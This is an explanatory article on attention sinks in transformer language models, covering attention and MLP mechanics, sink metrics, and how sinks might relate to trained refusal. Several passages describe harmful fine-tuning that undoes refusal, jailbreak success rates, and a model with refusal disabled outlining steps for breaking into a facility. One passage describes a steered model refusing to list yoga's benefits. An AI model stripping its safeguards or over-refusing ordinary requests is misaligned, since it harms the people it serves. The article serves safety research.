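# Attention sinks in transformer language models and their role in refusal

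## Attention, the residual stream and refusal

An attention sink is a token, most often the first in a text, that receives a large share of a language model's attention although it carries little meaning. A refusal is an answer in which a model declines a request. Both occur in transformers, the family of neural networks behind nearly all current chat assistants. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. One half of the network processed the source sentence and the other half produced the translation. Most chat models keep only the half that produces text. This half takes in a sequence of tokens, computes a probability for every possible next token, appends one token to the sequence and repeats.

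### From a message to a sequence of tokens

A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. A tokeniser splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 37,000 entries in Vaswani and colleagues' English-German system. The example below uses the message "Write a phishing email", a typical request for testing whether a model refuses. The common words are one token each. A tokeniser might split "phishing" in two, but the example treats it as one token.

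A chat model continues a sequence of tokens like any other language model, so software first wraps the conversation in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark who is speaking. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* gives the template of Mistral-7B-Instruct as an example. The sequence opens with the BOS ("beginning of sequence") token, which has no content of its own, followed by a marker that opens the user's turn, the message, and a marker that closes the turn. The model's answer starts after that. Zephyr-7B comes from the same base model but uses different markers, and its sequence in the guide's example begins with a role marker instead of a BOS token, so the first token differs from model to model.

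Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make chat models drastically worse, and that a duplicate BOS token, which is easy to add by accident, can also hurt performance. Many templates end with a few tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Without them, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

In a template like Mistral's the example has seven tokens: BOS, opening marker, "Write", "a", "phishing", "email", closing marker.

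### One attention head

The model looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, and this vector is the starting point of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers unless some layer removes it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write a layer as two additions. For the token at position $i$ in layer $l$,

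$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

The equations leave out normalisation and the encoding of word order. The attention term depends on the vectors of all tokens up to position $i$, while the MLP term depends only on the vector at position $i$. The word "phishing" can therefore affect the vector at "email" only through attention.

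An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, eight in the original design. From each token's residual stream a head computes three shorter vectors with three learned matrices. The query encodes what kind of token is relevant to the current one, the key is what the head matches queries against, and the value is the content that the head can pass on. If $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack these vectors for all tokens, one per row, the result is

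$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V .$$

This version of the formula, which includes the mask $M$, comes from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory. The product $QK^\top$ contains the dot product of each token's query with each token's key. Each query and key has $d_k$ entries, 64 in the original transformer. If the entries of both vectors have mean zero and variance one, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With $d_k = 64$, a typical dot product would have a magnitude of about 8, and dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ brings it back to about 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this step, large dot products would push the softmax into a range where training hardly changes the weights.

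The causal mask $M$ keeps later tokens out. It adds zero to the score of every token up to the current one and minus infinity to the score of every token after it. The softmax then turns the scores $s_{ij}$ in row $i$ into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

Suppose one head links nouns to the words that modify them, and $d_k = 4$, so the scaling divides each dot product by 2. With invented dot products, the row for "email" is as follows.

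| Token | Dot product | Score | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS token | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 |
| opening marker | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 |
| "Write" | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.095 |
| "a" | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 |
| "phishing" | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.704 |
| "email" | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.095 |
| closing marker | masked | −∞ | 0 | 0 |

The exponentials add up to about 28.5. Dividing each one by that total gives the weights, which sum to one apart from rounding. "Phishing" gets 70% of the attention.

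When the same head processes a noun with no modifier, no token in the row is relevant. If all six permitted scores are −3, each exponential is about 0.05 and their total is about 0.30, so every token gets a weight of 1/6. Lowering all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the weights, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. The weights always sum to 1, so a head can shift attention from one token to another but cannot lower the total. If the BOS token's score rises to 2 while the others stay at −3, the BOS token gets 97% of the weight. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks to this fixed total.

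The mask also makes the first token a special case. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1 whatever its query and key are. It is also the only token that every other token can attend to.

In Elhage and colleagues' account, the head then averages the value vectors using the attention weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix, which brings it back to the width of the residual stream. The head adds the result to the residual stream at "email", and the other heads independently add their own outputs there. Queries and keys determine which tokens the head draws on, while the value and output matrices determine what it moves. A high attention weight therefore doesn't prove that much information has moved. If 97% of the attention goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, that token adds almost nothing.

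### The MLP and the next token

After the attention layer comes the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). Vaswani and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2 ,$$

two matrix multiplications with a step between them that sets negative numbers to zero. Their version widened a vector from 512 to 2,048 entries and brought it back to 512. Within a layer the same MLP acts on every position, and at each position it has access to that token's vector alone. It can still work on what the heads have brought in. Once a head has carried "phishing" into the vector at "email", the MLP can respond to the combination, for instance by adding information that marks the text as being about fraud.

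After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the example, the first token of the answer depends on the vector at the closing marker. A model that goes on to refuse will put a high probability on a token such as "I", the start of "I cannot", while one that complies may start with "Subject".

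### How a model learns to refuse

Pre-training on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model requests with the answers they want and adjust its weights to make those answers more probable. If the answer to "Write a phishing email" is a refusal that begins "I cannot", training raises the probability of "I" after the closing marker, then of "cannot" after "I", and so on. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the highly graded ones more likely.

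In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) give a small example of harmful fine-tuning, which undoes behaviour that earlier training had put in. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 pairs of instruction and refusal, using three different methods meant to make the refusals last. All three models refused all ten harmful test prompts. After one pass of fine-tuning on 500 harmful question-and-answer pairs, their refusal rates fell to between 20% and 50%.

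Developers also no longer teach refusal as the only response to dangerous requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its method for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, o3, to either comply or refuse depending on the user's apparent intent. o3 gave the electrical values needed to set off fireworks material at a distance when the request was worded neutrally, but refused when a blunter prompt sought the same information. The newer method scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety, $s$, and helpfulness, $h$, and uses the product $r = h \cdot s$ as the reward. A full set of dangerous instructions gets no reward, because $s = 0$. A bare refusal with $s = 1$ and a helpfulness of, say, 0.2 gets a reward of only 0.2, while a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives might get 0.6. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes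 a growing line of post-training research that also favours explanations and safer alternatives. A safe model may therefore produce fewer refusals, which matters for studies that count them.

### How researchers score refusal

The cheapest test for refusal is to search an answer for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains any of twelve strings, including "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applies thirty such phrases to about 215,000 answers, and notes that an answer can contain a refusal phrase and still comply, and that the test can miss a refusal in unusual words. Arditi and colleagues give an example of the first error. After they disabled refusal in the model Qwen 72B, it declined to write a script for breaking into a chemical or biological facility but then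 outlined the steps.

They also use a faster measure that doesn't need a finished answer. They add up the probabilities of the tokens that usually begin a given model's refusals and take the log-odds of the sum, so a total of 0.9 gives ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. For some models the set contains only the token "I", so an answer that starts "I'm happy to help" would also count towards refusal.

The harmful score measures how often the model produces something unsafe, regardless of the answer's wording. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, a study of harmful fine-tuning, define it as the share of answers to unseen malicious prompts that a classifier judges unsafe. In *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), the model answers 700 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset for safety research, and an answer counts as harmful if the classifier puts the probability of any type of harm above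 0.4. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) uses 64 prompts, another classifier and a threshold of 0.6. These differences make harmful scores hard to compare across papers, and the survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that papers also use different names for the metric. A broken model can get a low harmful score because gibberish is not harmful. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* marks defences that work by breaking the model, whatever their score.

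Attack success rate is the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under an attack, such as a prompt written to get around refusal. The rate can depend heavily on how answers are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. Attacks in languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when answers were checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when another language model graded them. Part of the gap may come from refusals in the foreign language, which a list of English phrases would miss. The rate also depends on the number of tries. When the researchers drew 100 answers to each request without any attack, the success rate was 100% by phrase matching and 50% by the model's grading, so a test with one answer per prompt can make a model look safer than it is.

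None of these measures penalises a model for refusing everything. Detecting that requires an over-refusal test with harmless requests, and Arditi and colleagues ran one with 100 instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The unmodified models typically answered them. When the researchers added a refusal-inducing vector to the residual stream, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Because Alpaca requests are plainly innocent, a model could pass this test and still refuse legitimate questions about chemistry or computer security.

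A model's output can become less harmful without the model refusing more often. Akram and colleagues measured harm with OpenAI's moderation tool, on which a lower score means safer content. When they raised the strength of one component of their defence from 0.5 to 4.0, the score after harmful fine-tuning fell from 0.340 to 0.221, but the refusal rate was 40% at both settings. In a comparison of two defences, the one with the safer content refused less often, scoring 0.315 and refusing 20% of prompts, while the other scored 0.401 and refused 50%. The difference in refusal rates is not statistically significant with ten prompts and one run per setting, and a repeat of the 20% run gave 40%, so these figures cannot rank the defences. A single answer can also be harmless without being a refusal. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, a Llama-3 70B model in which Arditi and colleagues had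 disabled refusal offered to help and then explained why the Earth is round. An experiment that changes attention sinks and reports only a lower harmfulness score therefore does not establish whether the model refuses more often.

Su and colleagues find attention sinks across many kinds of transformer, while refusal is a behaviour that developers train into chat models. Liu and colleagues nevertheless claim that the two change together. If so, sinks may play a part in refusal or merely shift alongside it.

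## What an attention sink is and how it is measured

Attention sinks got their name from Guangxuan Xiao's work as an intern at Meta in the summer of 2023, when he was looking for a way to run a language model on conversations longer than the texts in its training. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* gives his account of the discovery. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*.

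### The streaming experiment

As a model generates text, it caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the conversation. An obvious way to limit its size is to keep only the entries for the most recent tokens, dropping the oldest entry whenever a new token arrives.

Xiao and colleagues judged this method by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each actual next token. At a perplexity of 5, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. They ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020.

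The first four tokens of a book can hardly help to predict its later chapters, and two further results confirm that their content matters little. Replacing them with four newline tokens gave a perplexity of 5.60, almost as good as with the original tokens. Predictions also stayed good when the model dropped the opening of the book and recomputed the keys and values of the recent tokens at each step, which put the oldest token in the window in the first position. Keeping the first four tokens was up to 22 times faster than this recomputation.

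The paper recommends keeping four initial tokens in the cache, but its figures show that most of the tested models need only one. The table gives perplexity on 400,000 tokens of books, by the number of initial tokens kept.

| Model | None | One | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
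| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

Only Llama-2-7B clearly improves with a second, third and fourth initial token, and the first still accounts for nearly all of its recovery. Without any initial tokens, Falcon and Pythia get noticeably worse, while MPT and Llama-2 collapse. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) likewise reports that the BOS token attracts by far the most attention in Llama 2 13B.

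Chat models fail in the same way. Llama-2-70B-Chat answered 91.3% of a set of easy science questions correctly when given them one at a time. When the questions came in one continuous stream and the cache held only recent tokens, its accuracy fell to 0.12%. Keeping the first four tokens in the cache as well raised it to 91.4%. Deleting the first tokens is therefore a poor test of whether sinks affect refusal, because the model can no longer write a coherent answer of any kind.

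Keeping the first tokens in the cache doesn't let a model use text that has been dropped from it. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to long texts correctly answered 75% of questions about a line 1,840 tokens back and none about a line 2,300 tokens back.

Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each and measured how much of the last token's attention went to the first token. In every layer except the lowest two, the share was high, often more than half. An even split would have given the first token about 0.02%.

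Dropping a sink token changes every other attention weight in the row. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the first token and 40% to everything else. Without the first token, the softmax scales the other weights up to sum to one, so each becomes 2.5 times as large. If the first token's value vector was close to zero, the head's output also becomes about 2.5 times as large. This happens in many heads at once, and the later layers were not trained on such inputs.

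Xiao took the name from graph theory, where a sink is a node with arrows leading in and none leading out. MIT HAN Lab acknowledges that researchers had already seen the pattern in BERT, a language model from 2018, which directs a surprising amount of attention to full stops and to the marker that separates two pieces of text.

### Three definitions

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 attention matrices for every text, too many to compare by eye, so researchers have proposed several formulas for measuring attention sinks. In the three below, as in the previous section, $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the text.

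Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count heads. For head $h$ in layer $l$ they average the attention that token $k$ receives from itself and from all later tokens. They then compute the share of heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\alpha_k^{(l,h)} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{ik}^{(l,h)}, \qquad \mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\left(\alpha_k^{(l,h)} > \epsilon\right).$$

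Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Gu and colleagues use $\epsilon = 0.3$ and texts of 64 tokens, and they acknowledge that no principle determines the best threshold. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) nevertheless applies the same threshold to Mamba, a family of models built on a different mechanism from the transformer's attention.

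The survey by Su and colleagues gives a criterion for tokens. It adds up all the attention that token $j$ receives and compares the total with the average total over all tokens:

$$\hat{A}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{ij} > \tau\,\mu_A, \qquad \mu_A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\hat{A}_k .$$

Each row of the matrix sums to 1, so the $T$ column totals add up to $T$ and their average is always 1. Because this average is 1, a token is a sink if its total exceeds $\tau$. The survey mentions $\tau = 1000$ as a value from earlier work, but a token's total cannot exceed $T$, so no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could qualify as a sink.

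Liu and colleagues first choose one sink token for the whole model and then measure each head against it:

$$k^{*} = \underset{k}{\arg\max}\sum_{h}\sum_{i \neq k} A_{ik}^{(h)}, \qquad \alpha_h = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i \neq k^{*}} A_{ik^{*}}^{(h)} .$$

The sink token $k^{*}$ is the token that receives the most attention from other tokens, summed over all heads. The sink value $\alpha_h$ is the average attention that head $h$ gives to $k^{*}$. Every text has a sink token under this definition, even if attention is spread almost evenly.

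### The same matrix under all three

The following invented matrix shows one head on a text of five tokens. Each row gives the attention weights of one token.

| From | BOS token | "Hello" | full stop | "Write" | "back" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS token | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Hello" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| full stop | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "Write" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
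| "back" | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Early tokens attend mostly to the BOS token, but from the full stop onward, tokens attend mostly to the full stop. Suppose this is the model's only head, with $\epsilon = 0.3$ for the first definition and $\tau = 2$ for the second, since the values in this example cannot reach 1,000.

| Definition | BOS token | "Hello" | full stop | "Write" | "back" | Sink |
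|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues: average | 0.46 | 0.125 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.10 | BOS token and full stop |
| Su and colleagues: total | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | BOS token |
| Liu and colleagues: average from other tokens | 0.325 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.025 | 0 | full stop |

The BOS token has the highest total partly because its weight on itself is always 1. Liu and colleagues leave out attention from a token to itself, and that alone puts the full stop ahead. The full stop gets its highest score under Gu and colleagues' formula, which divides its total by three, the number of tokens that can attend to it. Liu and colleagues divide by four for every token, so the zeros from tokens before the full stop lower its score.

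Adding a second head can change the first head's sink value. If the second head gave all its attention to the BOS token, that token would become the sink token for both heads. The first head's sink value would then fall from 0.35 to 0.325, even though its attention matrix had not changed.

In longer texts, the definitions mostly agree about the first token. With 64 tokens, that token's attention to itself can raise Gu and colleagues' average above Liu and colleagues' sink value by at most 1/64, or about 0.016. The definitions still differ on sinks later in the text. They also measure different things, so if a head's average attention to the first token falls from 0.9 to 0.5, its sink value falls too, but a count of heads above 0.3 stays the same.

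### The effect of text length

Gu and colleagues averaged their metric over 100 sequences at several lengths and found that it tends to fall as the text gets longer, and to fall more steeply when the threshold is stricter. They chose a threshold of 0.3 partly because it made the metric less sensitive to length, and they recommend comparing models only at a fixed length.

Part of the fall follows from the formula. If every token after the first gives the first token a weight $w$, the average over $T$ tokens is $w + (1-w)/T$, because it includes the first token's weight on itself, which is always 1. For $w = 0.29$, the average is 0.301 with 64 tokens and 0.296 with 128, so the head is no longer counted at 128 tokens even though $w$ is the same.

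Competition in the softmax can have a larger effect. Suppose the first token's score is 5 and every other token's score is 0. The 64th token then gives the first one $e^5/(e^5+63)$, about 70% of its attention, while the 1,024th gives it only 13%. The first token's score would need to be about 8.3 higher than the others to get half of the 4,096th token's attention. In Llama-2-7B, the first token often gets more than half at that distance, much more than a score of 5 would give it in this example.

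A fixed $\tau$ in the survey's criterion has the opposite problem, because the test becomes more lenient as the text grows. The first token passes exactly when Gu and colleagues' average exceeds $\tau/T$. With $\tau = 1000$, that threshold is 0.24 in a text of 4,096 tokens and 0.10 in one of 10,000.

Sink values are not affected by the first token's attention to itself, but they still depend on how many other tokens compete for attention. This is a concern for sink divergence, which is a head's sink value on harmful answers minus its sink value on refusals, because refusals are often much shorter than harmful answers to the same prompt.

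### Which tokens become sinks

The first token is usually the sink, whether or not it is a BOS token. Gu and colleagues tested texts made of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. In Llama-2-7B, 90% of heads still passed the threshold, compared with 92% on natural text. In Mistral-7B, 75% passed, compared with 97%. When they repeated a single token 64 times, the metric fell to zero in both models. In these models, a text of identical tokens produces the same vector at every position, so the first token can't be distinguished from the rest. GPT2-XL adds a different learned vector at each position, and 62% of its heads still passed on repeated tokens.

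Sinks can also appear later in a text. Su and colleagues list delimiters, such as full stops and newlines, and words that carry little meaning among these later sinks. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, distinguish two kinds of sink by the layer in which they form. Primary sinks form in the same early layer as the sink at the first token and last through the rest of the network. In their Llama-2-7B-Chat example, the first and 11th tokens are primary sinks. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason step by step, the first three tokens are primary sinks, and the second and third belong to the chat template.

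Secondary sinks form in middle layers and can appear anywhere in a text. In one output of the DeepSeek model, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 had ordinary vectors up to layer 22 and then became sinks. Such sinks last for 2 to 22 layers and attract less attention than the first token. Wong and colleagues count a token as a secondary sink if the cosine similarity between its vector and that of the BOS token exceeds 0.95. This further definition is based on the vector's direction, so it can include a token whose share of attention would fall below the thresholds above.

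Whether a model has secondary sinks depends on its family and size. On the same 30 solutions to competition mathematics problems, Wong and colleagues counted 75 secondary sinks in the DeepSeek model, 33,727 in Qwen3-32B and none in Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters also had none. In Qwen3-14B, about 20% of the secondary sinks were newlines, and the digits 1, 0, 9 and 2 together made up another 32%. Digits are common in mathematical texts, so these proportions may differ in ordinary conversation.

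Liu and colleagues observed two sink tokens in Gemma2-9B-Instruct, one of the models in their safety experiments, but their formula counts only the stronger one. If a head gives 0.4 of its attention to the first sink and 0.3 to the second, its sink value is 0.4, although the two sinks together receive 0.7. If a different answer moved 0.05 from the first sink to the second, the sink value would drop to 0.35 while the total stayed the same. A change in sink value is therefore harder to interpret in Gemma 2 than in a model with one sink.

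### Differences between heads, layers and models

By Gu and colleagues' metric, the first token is a sink in 77% of heads in GPT2-XL, 92% in Llama-2-7B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in Llama-3-8B. Even Pythia-14M, with 14 million parameters, has sinks. MIT HAN Lab cites a figure of 80% for Llama 3.1 405B from another study. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) classifies 52% to 81% of all heads in three models of about a billion parameters as first-token heads, requiring at least thirtyfold selectivity for the first token. Because the criteria differ, we cannot tell from these figures whether larger models have more sinks or fewer. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports the same pattern in many heads of a recent model that attends to only part of its input.

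Gu and colleagues also compared base models with their chat versions, which is more directly relevant to refusal. The share of sink heads changed little in three of the models, going from 92.5% to 92.9% in Llama-2-7B, from 91.7% to 90.9% in Llama-2-13B and from 99.0% to 98.9% in Llama-3-8B, but it fell from 97.5% to 88.3% in Mistral-7B. Post-training thus creates few new sink heads. It could still change how much attention sink heads give the sink, but counting the heads above a threshold would mostly not detect this.

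The lowest layers usually have the weakest sinks. In Llama-2-7B, the lowest two layers attend mainly to recent tokens, and *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* found no first-token heads in the lowest four layers of Pythia 1B at any of the ten training stages it examined. Liu and colleagues show that in Llama3-8B-Instruct the first head of layer 1 has a low sink value and the first head of layer 32 has a high one. The pattern varies in higher layers. Su and colleagues describe sinks that strengthen through the middle and deep layers, whereas in Wong and colleagues' DeepSeek model, attention to the BOS token dips in the middle layers, where the secondary sinks appear.

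A single head can also switch between the sink and other tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and attends to the BOS token otherwise. The head's sink value on a text will depend largely on how many apostrophes the text contains.

Evidence is mixed on whether a text's subject affects attention sinks. Gu and colleagues found that their metric hardly changed across the 17 kinds of text in the Pile, a large training dataset. However, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) compares two prompts in Pythia 410M and reports clear differences in attention to the BOS token in the middle and last layers. The two results are compatible, because a head's sink strength can vary between prompts and still stay above the 0.3 threshold. A difference in sink values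 between two sets of answers could therefore come from ordinary differences in wording, punctuation or length rather than from anything related to safety.

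## How the first position becomes a sink

The sink at the first token of Llama-2-7B starts in the third layer. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the length of the first token's vector through the network and found that it rises sharply at the same depth. MLPs and normalisation treat every position the same way, so they reason that the difference between the first token and the others must start in attention.

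### The mark left by the causal mask

The first token attends only to itself, so each head passes on that token's value vector unmixed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that, for this token, the attention layer reduces to multiplication by a matrix that is the same for every prompt. Every later token gets a weighted average of several value vectors, and averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector.

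Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, calculate the effect in a simplified model. All value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine similarity $\alpha$ with a common direction, and are otherwise random. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If a token gives the attention weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of its attention output $c$ is

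$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2 .$$

The first token has a single attention weight of 1, so its output has length 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over four tokens, the squared weights sum to $4 \times (1/4)^2 = 1/4$. With $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the squared length is 0.625 and the length is about 0.79. Peng and colleagues measured a similar difference in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, where the average length was 0.87 at the first position, 0.79 at the third and 0.59 about sixty tokens later.

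The two papers disagree about what distinguishes the first token. Li and colleagues fed Llama-2-7B random tokens and measured how much each entry of the attention output varied from text to text. The variation was greatest at the first position and fell sharply after it. The output matrix tends to give larger weights to the entries in which the first token varies most, so the difference is still present in the residual stream. Peng and colleagues argue that the first token's output is easy to detect because its direction is more stable across texts, but their own model implies that it is less stable. With $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the first token's output has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the common direction, compared with about 0.89 for the average over four tokens. They do find that the vector at the first position points in a fairly stable direction after the first layer, but by then that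 layer's MLP has also acted on it.

Li and colleagues tested their explanation by turning another token into a sink. They blocked the 11th token from attending to anything before it and left the attention of later tokens unchanged. In both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, the 11th token became a new sink. In a second experiment they took the token's attention output $o$ and increased its distance from the average value vector $\mu$:

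$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu).$$

The larger $\lambda$ was, the more attention the token received. Multiplying the whole output by $\lambda$ also made the vector longer but did not have this effect. The paper calls the decisive property variance. Within a single text, the experiment changes how far the token's output lies from the average.

The same mechanism explains some of the exceptions in the previous section. Sun and colleagues found that full stops and newlines attend strongly to themselves in the early layers, so their attention outputs, like the first token's, contain little from other tokens. In Gu and colleagues' repeated-token texts, the value vectors are identical, so averaging them changes nothing and every token is marked like the first.

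### How the MLPs amplify the mark

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few entries of a token's vector. Sun and colleagues traced their source by comparing what each attention layer and each MLP adds to the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B they come from the MLP of the second layer, and in Qwen3-8B from the MLP of the seventh. They stay in the residual stream because the layers that follow add values that are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the end of the network, in the 31st of 32 layers in Llama-2-7B, another MLP cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

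The models in question use a newer type of MLP called SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big).$$

Two matrices each widen the vector, $\odot$ multiplies the two results entry by entry, and a third matrix brings the product back to the original width. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. In the MLP that produces the massive activations, some rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ point in nearly the same direction as the matching rows of $W_{\text{up}}$, so the product is close to a square. For an affected entry $k$ of the output,

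$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top x)^2 ,$$

where $s$ is a direction of length 1 and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. If one token's vector extends ten times as far along $s$ as another's, its output in entry $k$ is a hundred times as large. This is how a modest difference after attention can turn into an enormous one. All the affected entries share nearly the same $s$, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

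Li and colleagues traced the process to individual weights. In the second layer of Llama-2-7B, hidden unit 7,890 of the MLP has exceptionally large input weights. It responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to later ones, and it writes mainly to a few entries of the residual stream, including entry 2,533.

Almost any token produces massive activations if it comes first. Sun and colleagues placed every token of the vocabulary at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens produced massive activations there. Few did so at later positions. The tokens that did not produce them at the first position were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training.

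### A nearly constant vector

Before each attention layer and each MLP, these models normalise the vector, a step that the layer equations in the first section left out:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries and $\|h\|$ is the vector's length. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Suppose two different first tokens have the four-entry vectors (1000, 2, −1, 3) and (1000, −3, 2, 1). Without the gains, normalisation turns them into about (2, 0.004, −0.002, 0.006) and (2, −0.006, 0.004, 0.002). What distinguished the two tokens has almost vanished.

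Real models behave similarly. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, the vectors of tokens with massive activations differ before the amplifying MLP but have cosine similarities close to 1 after it. Li and colleagues found that entry 2,533 of the first token's normalised vector at the input to the third layer was about 1.26, roughly 263 times the average size of the entries.

In a chat model whose template always begins with the same BOS token, the vector at the first position is the same in every conversation, because the BOS token cannot attend to the user's message. Its key and value in every head are therefore the same whether the user asks for a phishing email or a poem, so the sink at this position can't carry information about whether a request is harmful. If a head gives the sink more attention in one conversation than in another, the difference must come from the queries and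 keys of later tokens. Fine-tuning can change the sink's key and value because it changes the model's weights.

### A short key at a small angle

A nearly constant vector produces a nearly constant key. Each head computes the key by multiplying the normalised vector by its key matrix. Only a few entries of the vector are large, so the key depends on only a few rows of that matrix. Sun and colleagues found that the keys of sink tokens usually lie in a space of one or two dimensions. A head has a sink if its queries point more towards this key than towards the keys of ordinary tokens.

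Gu and colleagues separated length from angle by writing the dot product as

$$q \cdot k = \|q\|\,\|k\|\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between query and key. They measured each factor in Llama-3-8B. Once the massive activations have formed, the first token's vector in the residual stream is far longer than the others, but its keys and values are much shorter than the average for other tokens. The product of query length and key length is therefore comparatively small for the first token. Its cosine with the queries is large, and this is enough to give it the highest score. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT2-Large show the same pattern. Short keys and values, the values especially, also occur in Pythia-1B.

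The learned gains may explain how such a long vector can produce a short key. Peng and colleagues observed in Llama-3.1-8B that the gains shrink the massive entries to about the size of ordinary ones, while most of the other entries stay closer to zero than they do in other tokens. The key and value matrices therefore receive a small input.

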